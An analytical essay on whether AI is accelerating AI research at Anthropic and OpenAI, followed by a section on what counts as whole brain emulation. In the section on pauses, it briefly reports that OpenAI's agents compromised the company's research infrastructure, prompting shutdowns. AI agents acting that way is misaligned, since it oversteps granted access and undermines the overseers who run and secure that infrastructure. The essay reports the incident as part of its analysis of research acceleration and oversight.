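On 17 September Anthropic announced that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. (A Reuters story in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting figure as 1% in March.) Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means level AL4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution by itself. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, but none had reached AL5.

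Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-made work and the lack of any standard method. The rise is therefore more trustworthy than the 26% figure itself. A model that overrates AI's work would presumably have done so in February too, and a constant bias can't easily create a steep rise where there was none. Employees may have started to write more about what their agents do, which could explain part of the rise, but hardly all of it.

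OpenAI measures different things, so the figures can't be used to rank the two companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was still below the human total. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts an agent's hours whether or not the agent solves the problem.

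OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's own data, over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Coding, technical help and experiment monitoring grew, while people continued to choose what to work on and which results to pursue.

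Changes in how OpenAI researchers seek help are more persuasive evidence, because measuring them requires neither an AI rater nor a definition of "leads". Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions.

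AI is doing a rising share of the work, mostly as an assistant, but that share doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude's part now took no time while everything else went on as before, research would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, people and machines would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code that human review of it has become the constraint.

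### Whether AI is improving faster

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, produces one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, tests each new model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The measure has become a poor guide to the latest models because the tasks are too easy for them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The true figure might be 17 hours or 40, so the series cannot show whether growth sped up after that point.

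The same document mentions CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. This shows rapid progress at a useful research task, but a saturated test has the same defect as the time horizon.

The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids the problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the index draws on 37 of them, and that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024. AI systems did very little research then, so the index can evidently accelerate for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Todd, writing before METR had looked inside Anthropic, concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large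 acceleration. He also worried that a recent jump in ability might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain.

METR then got access to much better data. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's internal records on computing, training and test scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

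Most of the published support for this estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The index has no natural unit, so a doubling on it is not quite a doubling of ability, and combining the benchmarks differently could make the bend in the line sharper or gentler. METR cautions that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and so might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also suspects that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth look like acceleration.

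Industry-wide figures give some support to that last suspicion. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the assessment, METR gets a speed-up of only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2024 and has since caught up, part of its doubled pace would be a one-off. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. With reasonable changes to the method, the estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

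The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. He thinks three internal models make that argument hard to sustain. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, so the evidence against a one-time jump is only a few months old.

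Even so, the estimate deserves some weight because it was unexpected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not foreseen substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. It seems more likely than not that Anthropic's models are improving considerably faster than they did before October 2025. It is much less clear whether they are improving 1.4 times or twice as fast, and whether the same is true at other companies.

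### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports this figure. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, each year it gains an extra year of progress at that old pace, and AI supplies 0.8 of the extra year. Without AI, the company's pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore be making its progress about two thirds faster, which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

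METR reached this number partly by ruling out other explanations for the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which answers Todd's worry, at least for Anthropic. Other possible causes were a burst of hiring, a large amount of new data and a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, any of these may have started the acceleration, but METR does not think they can explain why it has lasted.

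The timing makes this explanation awkward. The line bends in October 2025, when both METR and Anthropic believe that causes other than AI contributed much to the acceleration. On this account, AI then became the main cause within a year, yet the line has no obvious second bend. That is possible if the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew. But then the October bend is weak evidence about AI's effect, and the 80% must come mainly from other evidence.

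Readers cannot examine most of that evidence. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His reason is fair, but the 80% is still the judgement of a few well-informed people who say they are very unsure of it.

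Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model reported being on average around twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, citing its own research showing that people's answers to similar questions tend to be badly calibrated.

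The twelvefold figure could be true even if the company's pace only doubled. If staff did 55% of the work twelve times as fast and the other 45% at the old speed, the whole would go about twice as fast. Speeding up the 55% further would add little. Even if it took no time at all, the whole would run at only about 2.2 times its original speed until AI began to help with the rest.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

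For an intelligence explosion, the pace must keep rising after it has doubled. Suppose that AI went from its old rate to twice that rate while making two years' worth of progress, counted at the old rate. At least three continuations fit this history:

| What happens to the pace from now on | Pace after one year | Pace after two years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | 2 times the old rate | 2 times |
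| It rises by half the old rate for each old year's worth of progress | 3.3 times | 5.4 times |
| It doubles for every two old years' worth of progress | 6.5 times | infinite after 17 months |

The top row of the table describes a better tool, the middle row describes a real feedback loop that grows exponentially, and the bottom row describes a mathematical singularity, which something would have to interrupt. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but gave her own view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), posted the day after the assessment appeared. She writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She is right to call it naive, because the result depends almost entirely on which row one assumes.

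Choosing between the rows requires knowing whether the pace was still rising at the end of the period, which a single slope for the whole year since October 2025 does not show. The successive published estimates increase, but they do not settle the question either. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document that accompanied the model), as Mowshowitz reports. The card for the later Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7, and METR then arrived at 1.9. METR explained that its figure was higher than the one for Haiku because it had included newer, unreleased models. New models would keep pulling the average up if the pace were rising, but with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the increase could also be due to chance.

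Growth in compute also makes these measurements harder to interpret. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute was still growing and contributed to progress both before and after the pace increased. OpenAI notes that its researchers each ran more experiments in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that its available compute had also grown significantly. The claim that AI research could speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips is stronger, and neither company has tested it. Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) suggest that it does not plan to test it either.

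Research growth is also harder to accelerate when AI does only part of the work. The condition that r, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1 assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, an improvement in software adds less to the total research effort. If software that is 10% more efficient adds only 5% to that effort, r must exceed 2 for growth to accelerate, and the central estimates of r in the earlier work lay between 1.2 and 1.9. On those numbers, today's kind of assistance would speed up research, but growth would accelerate only as AI took over more of the remaining work. The actual percentage added to research effort is unknown, and neither Anthropic's 26% nor OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days measures it.

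METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks. OpenAI expects some bottlenecks to appear as automation advances, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit once other constraints ease.

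Anthropic has nevertheless announced that it expects AI research to speed itself up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists three conditions for meeting that threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues, which is close to saying that the process is self-reinforcing.

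In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. After the November assessment, Cotra concluded that the company had crossed it. On 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest public model, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, it declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on the models it already had.

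It makes sense for a safety rule to count expectations, because a company that waited for proof would take its precautions too late. Test scores lag behind the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast of acceleration doesn't show that AI research is already speeding itself up, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

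Anthropic has motives both for and against making the declaration. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan, so the declaration may please investors. But it also brings forward expensive plans for security and for monitoring the company's own research, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic's managers probably believe the declaration, and they have seen the redacted data. That should move an outsider somewhat towards the lower rows of the table, but less than a published measurement of a rising pace would.

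### Pauses as a brake

The growth equation does not account for decisions to halt or restrict research, and OpenAI made several in 2026. On 20 July it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in the incident that also involved Hugging Face. It temporarily shut down the service that runs the isolated environments for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, after preliminary signs that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure environments.

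OpenAI's published figures suggest that pausing work on one model does little to slow research as a whole. In the training work it analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. Some of the work that moved to other models was presumably less valuable than experiments on the best model, so the pause may have slowed progress more than the total suggests. But to reliably limit how much AI research speeds itself up, a restriction would have to cover the computing power itself, or every model that could use it.

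Several people in charge of the research have asked for a wider slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for voluntary restraint and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that the company described how AI was speeding up its research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar appeal on 12 September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei listed in a later essay five elements that he thinks any effective legislation must contain.

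As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone because it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic finished training its newest internal model in September or October, and METR estimated a doubled pace for October, so Amodei's appeal had not visibly slowed Anthropic by then.

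## What counts as simulating a complete brain

None of the AI systems at Anthropic or OpenAI works by copying a brain. Sceptics who want to see a simulated parrot or crow first are thinking of a different technology, and whether anyone has achieved it depends heavily on what "simulated" and "complete" mean. A company announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and much of the dispute that followed was about these words.

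### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) borrows a distinction from computer science between a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, and an emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. For example, a program that runs an old console's games on a laptop is an emulator because it reproduces how the console's processor and memory handle each instruction, although it ignores the electronics underneath.

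They also give a stricter version. Suppose that a brain has an internal state x(t) at time t, receives inputs I and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state and rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if, from a matching starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Two models can therefore behave identically even though only one is an emulation, and an observer who sees only the outputs can't tell which.

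*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns to write in the diarist's style and express the diarist's views. If someone asks it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. Many different mechanisms could have produced the same pages, and nothing in the training steers the model towards the right one. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the project, says that large language models are in a sense already brain simulators, because they replicate some human behaviour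 with a different architecture.

The sceptics' demand for a crow's complete brain makes most sense as a demand for an emulation. If matching a crow's outputs were enough, a robot crow run by an ordinary AI system could satisfy them, which is surely not what they mean.

Researchers might be able to emulate a crow's brain without understanding how crows think. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that they would need only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, without knowing why the tissue is arranged as it is. They concede that, in practice, researchers need some understanding to recognise which data are relevant and to test the result.

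### "Whole" and "minimal"

The term "whole brain" has no standard definition, so Zanichelli and colleagues set a threshold of 90% of the brain's neurons. Their website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a stricter threshold of 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. Both thresholds count every neuron equally. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, so a model could omit 14,000 and still meet the 90% threshold. The omitted neurons could include all of the descending neurons, which number only a little over 1,000 and carry commands from the brain towards the body, and the model would then have no way to move anything.

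Zanichelli and colleagues also rate the inside of a model on seven scales. One is plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with experience. Another is neuromodulation, the action of chemicals such as dopamine, which alter how whole groups of neurons respond. A third is the neuron model. A point neuron has no spatial structure and fires when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, while more detailed models divide each cell into compartments with their own electrical states. The last column lists what they require for a "minimal brain emulation".

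| Scale | Least like a brain | Most like a brain | Minimal emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or invented | Complete map with verified synapses | Accurate map at the level of synapses |
| Neurons covered | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Nearly all of the brain's neurons |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons | A diversity of types |
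| Plasticity | None | Connections grow and disappear | No requirement |
| Neuron model | Units that do not fire pulses | Neurons with compartments | Point neurons or better |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | No requirement |
| Timing | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough to follow individual pulses |

They rate a model's outputs separately, by the complexity of its behaviour, its individual character, how well it copes with unfamiliar situations, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. A language model could score fairly well on some of these but near the bottom of most rows in the table. A minimal emulation could have the opposite profile. Since the criteria do not mention plasticity or neuromodulation, it could be a brain that never learns anything and responds the same way whether hungry or full.

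Zanichelli and colleagues state that meeting the criteria does not show that an emulation is accurate. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the model's predictions with the living animal. A model could have the right neurons and connections but the wrong strength at most of its synapses.

Sandberg and Bostrom's older list of success criteria fits the sceptics' demand better, because it describes what the finished emulation should do. A parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them are useful but are not yet an emulation. A functional emulation produces the right kind of basic brain activity, such as sleep or wakefulness. A species-generic emulation produces the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An individual emulation also keeps most of one animal's memories and skills, so people who knew the animal should recognise it. Further criteria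 concern social roles, consciousness and personal identity. The sceptics need a species-generic crow, since their argument doesn't depend on which crow it is. A minimal emulation without plasticity would fall short because it could not learn.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome resembles a circuit diagram without the component values. For example, two neurons that connect to each other can work as a simple memory or as a switch, with the same wiring. If they excite each other, a brief signal to either can keep both active, so the pair works as a memory. If they inhibit each other, the more active one silences the other, so the pair works as a switch.

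Most connectomes come from electron microscope images, which show where the synapses are but reveal little about their chemistry. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these images mostly don't show which transmitter each neuron releases, which receptors the receiving cell has, or how its ion channels (the pores that let electrical charge in and out) are distributed. These features determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Modellers guess at them, often by taking the number of synapses between two cells as a measure of strength and using software to infer from the images whether a neuron excites or inhibits others.

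Other influences don't travel along the wiring. Animals' brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also matter. Even a complete inventory of cells and synapses would give the brain's structure but not its state at a particular moment. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, characterise that state by such things as ion concentrations and receptor densities.

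Recordings from living brains can supply some of the missing values, but researchers rarely have recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. Even with both, recordings are often not enough, because several sets of synaptic strengths can produce the same activity. Experimenters have to intervene to tell which set is correct, for instance by switching chosen neurons on or off with light and measuring how other neurons respond.

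### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire individual pulses. Level 5 adds ion channels and electrical currents, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two people hoped that a less detailed level would be enough, and two thought that an emulation might need the states or positions of protein complexes, at least at first. The point neurons of a minimal emulation belong to level 4, the least detailed of the three levels favoured in the poll.

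All these estimates assume that details stop mattering below some level. This is true of some systems, such as computers, where one can predict what the machine will do from its logic operations without tracking the currents in its transistors. In turbulent fluids, however, small eddies affect large ones, and no coarse description is reliable. If brains were like turbulence at every scale, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

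The best argument for tolerating some error in a simulation is that real brains are noisy. Their components never behave exactly the same way twice, but animals still walk, feed and recognise one another. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, nobody could distinguish its behaviour from something the original might have done. Accepting any behaviour the original could plausibly have produced also allows for chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until predictions fail. Networks of just three neurons can be chaotic, so requiring outputs to match exactly would probably rule out emulating any brain.

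But small causes can have visible effects, as in an experiment Sandberg and Bostrom cite, where stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. A more general worry is that a model's errors may not be random. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equal inputs and a model gets each one wrong by about 20%, independently of the others. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by only about 0.6%. If the model instead makes every input 20% too strong, the total is 20% too high. Leaving out a neuromodulator is closer to the second case, because one chemical shifts the responses of many cells in the same direction. Tolerance of random wiring errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can omit a whole class of chemical signals.

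Adding detail doesn't guarantee success either. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, an experiment described below, cites the Blue Brain Project, a large Swiss effort to build highly detailed models of brain tissue, as a failure the field should learn from. Zanichelli and colleagues treat how much detail is needed as a strictly empirical question and propose to answer it in small animals. Researchers could measure everything they can in a worm, a young fish or a fly, build a model, and find out which features they can remove before its predictions get worse. Nobody has yet done this for a complete brain, so the evidence doesn't show whether point neurons are enough.

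### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world’s first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors" in a post quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Chief executive Michael Andregg wrote, "This is, in our view, a real uploaded animal," according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

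The company then explained its method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system combines existing models of a fly's brain, visual pathway and body, and runs them in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model, a network of about 140,000 point neurons with the wiring of a real fly's brain, computes its response.
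3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons that the team picked by hand. One sets forward speed, a pair called DNa01 and DNa02 controls steering, others trigger grooming, and a motor neuron for the mouthparts starts feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into movements of the joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

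The controllers in the fourth step produce the fly's walk, and they had learned to imitate real flies before Eon attached the brain model. In a living fly, much of the walking is controlled by circuits in the nerve cord (the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord), which Eon's model lacks. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable for a study of steering, but a viewer of the video would naturally assume that the brain model was moving the legs.

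Eon says its model includes only a few senses and behaviours and largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects outputs such as turning speed. Eon calls the simulated visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does. It also warns that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours, and that the results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

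The brain model does fairly well against the criteria for a minimal emulation. It uses an actual connectome, its point neurons fire individual pulses, and it covers nearly the whole brain. The announcement mentioned more than 125,000 neurons, a figure that The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeats. If the total is 140,000, that is about 89%, close to the 90% threshold. The model is weak on cell types, because it distinguishes neurons that excite from neurons that inhibit but leaves out the variety of ion channels that makes real neurons respond differently. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, published the model with colleagues in 2024, before it had a body, so if it is a minimal emulation, it already was one then. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 criteria and holds shares in Eon, as the website for those criteria discloses.

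Saying that the fly was uploaded is a much stronger claim, and neuroscientists objected at once. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, argues that a body with built-in walking skills hides the failures of the brain model. The body's controllers turn even a badly timed brain signal into a tidy step. The virtual world also hides failures, because it presents one task at a time and may leave the fly only one sensible thing to do. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network might produce a walking fly if attached to this body in the same way.

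Turaga is probably right about the walking. Choosing between behaviours is a harder test of the wiring, because a signal from the sugar sensors has to cross a huge network and reach the feeding neurons without also setting off the grooming neurons. An untrained random network would be unlikely to do that. But Shiu and his colleagues had already shown this selectivity in their 2024 model, and a short script that linked sugar to feeding and dust to grooming would look much the same on screen. The video therefore adds little evidence about the brain model. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

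Similar claims followed the release of a male fly's connectome, when people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and controlling a robot. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) looked for the code behind the videos and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had trained on a single song and couldn't play any other, which is another example of the diary problem.

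### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington showed that lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain has been simulated accurately. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body.

*C. elegans* is a legless worm with 302 neurons. The team built a network from its connectome and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. They then connected 148 sensors in a virtual fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, and added an artificial neural network that translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. They kept the worm's connections fixed and trained only the added network, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the recorded joint movements of real flies.

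The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Yet a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in its whole body, and worms do not walk. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is scientifically meaningless and is not an emulation, because its parts have lost their biological roles. In their view, the worm's network only supplies varied activity from which the translator can pick out useful patterns, and a random network would work equally well.

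The sphinx is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that a realistic walk does not imply a realistic brain. Eon's method differs in that Eon chose the brain-to-body links by hand, but in both systems the learning that makes the walk lifelike happens outside the brain model. The sphinx also makes it harder to interpret models that pair a brain with a body of the same species. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the complete wiring of a fly's brain as the structure of a network that controls a fly's body. The matching species make this model more plausible than the sphinx, but successful walking alone cannot show that the match matters.

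The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews in August 2026. Its editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more analysis. The most serious criticism is that Brunton and colleagues asserted that a random network would work but never tested one, or a shuffled version of the worm's connectome. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether the worm's wiring helped. It may have, because worms crawl by rhythmic wriggling and walking is also rhythmic. Two reviewers suggest that the translator might have used a real rhythm-generating circuit in the worm to drive the fly. One of them doubts that the method would work as well for non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

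Despite these objections, the inference from behaviour still fails, because a worm's rhythm circuit inside a fly would not be a fly's brain. But the objections do limit how far the result generalises. Another reviewer notes that copying a short stretch of movement may be an easy task, in which case success would reveal little even about a model made entirely from biological data. Brunton and colleagues also knew from the start that their model was nonsense. The third reviewer asks how they could have told whether the model was sound if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, a question the paper does not answer.

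### Tests that a simulated animal would have to pass

One way to judge whether a simulation is complete is to compare its internal activity with the animal's. Researchers can hold back some recordings of brain activity while they build a model, then check whether the model predicts them. The Carboncopies Foundation wants a fly model's neurons to fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly is idle. One of its proposed tests examines the fly's internal compass, a group of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. If the model's compass drifts or never forms, the model is wrong even if its body walks perfectly.

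Interventions are a stricter test, because a model can learn to predict ordinary activity without capturing what causes it. An experimenter can silence the same neurons in the animal and in the model and see whether both respond the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues want verification to include both such interventions and behaviour in a body.

Behaviour is still useful evidence when nobody has trained the model to produce it. A species-generic emulation should cope with unfamiliar surroundings, act differently when hungry and when fed, and learn from experience at about the animal's own rate. Each of these results needs to be compared with those from a model that has the same body and training but shuffled wiring, a control the sphinx paper lacked. If the shuffled version does equally well, the animal's specific wiring doesn't explain the result. To count as an upload of one particular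 animal, the model would also need that animal's memories.

No laboratory can yet run the internal tests across a complete brain. The most complete simultaneous recordings of neurons cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and roughly half of the worm's nervous system, and the methods used are usually too slow to detect individual pulses.

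## Which brains have been mapped and simulated so far

To emulate a brain, researchers record the activity of a living brain, map the wiring of a dead one, and build a computer model that they adjust until it matches the recordings. Laboratories have mapped the entire central nervous system of an adult fly, and one team has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody has recorded as many as nine tenths of any animal's neurons at once. The size of a model is therefore a poor measure of how closely it resembles a brain.

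### Recording, mapping and running

Electrodes can time each pulse a neuron fires to within a millisecond, but they can record only a few thousand neurons at most in one experiment. To follow more, researchers genetically alter an animal so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. This method, called calcium imaging, can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex (the outer layer of the brain), but at that scale it takes only two pictures a second, too slow to show individual pulses.

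Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that following every neuron in a mouse would take 14 billion readings a second, assuming 70 million neurons and 200 readings a second from each. The million-neuron recordings supply about two million a second, or one seven-thousandth of that. Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Apart from some speculative ideas, Zanichelli and colleagues see no technology coming that could record a whole mouse brain cell by cell. Modellers would have to infer what most of its neurons do from their structure and chemistry, an approach Schons concedes is still speculative.

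Mapping is easier because a dead brain does not move. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or merging two into one. This proofreading takes the most labour. According to Schons, a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

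The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in 2025 prices for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Better software should reduce it further, since Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Another mapping method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with an absorbent polymer until a light microscope can show individual synapses. Researchers can also use it to label chosen proteins, which could provide some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss.

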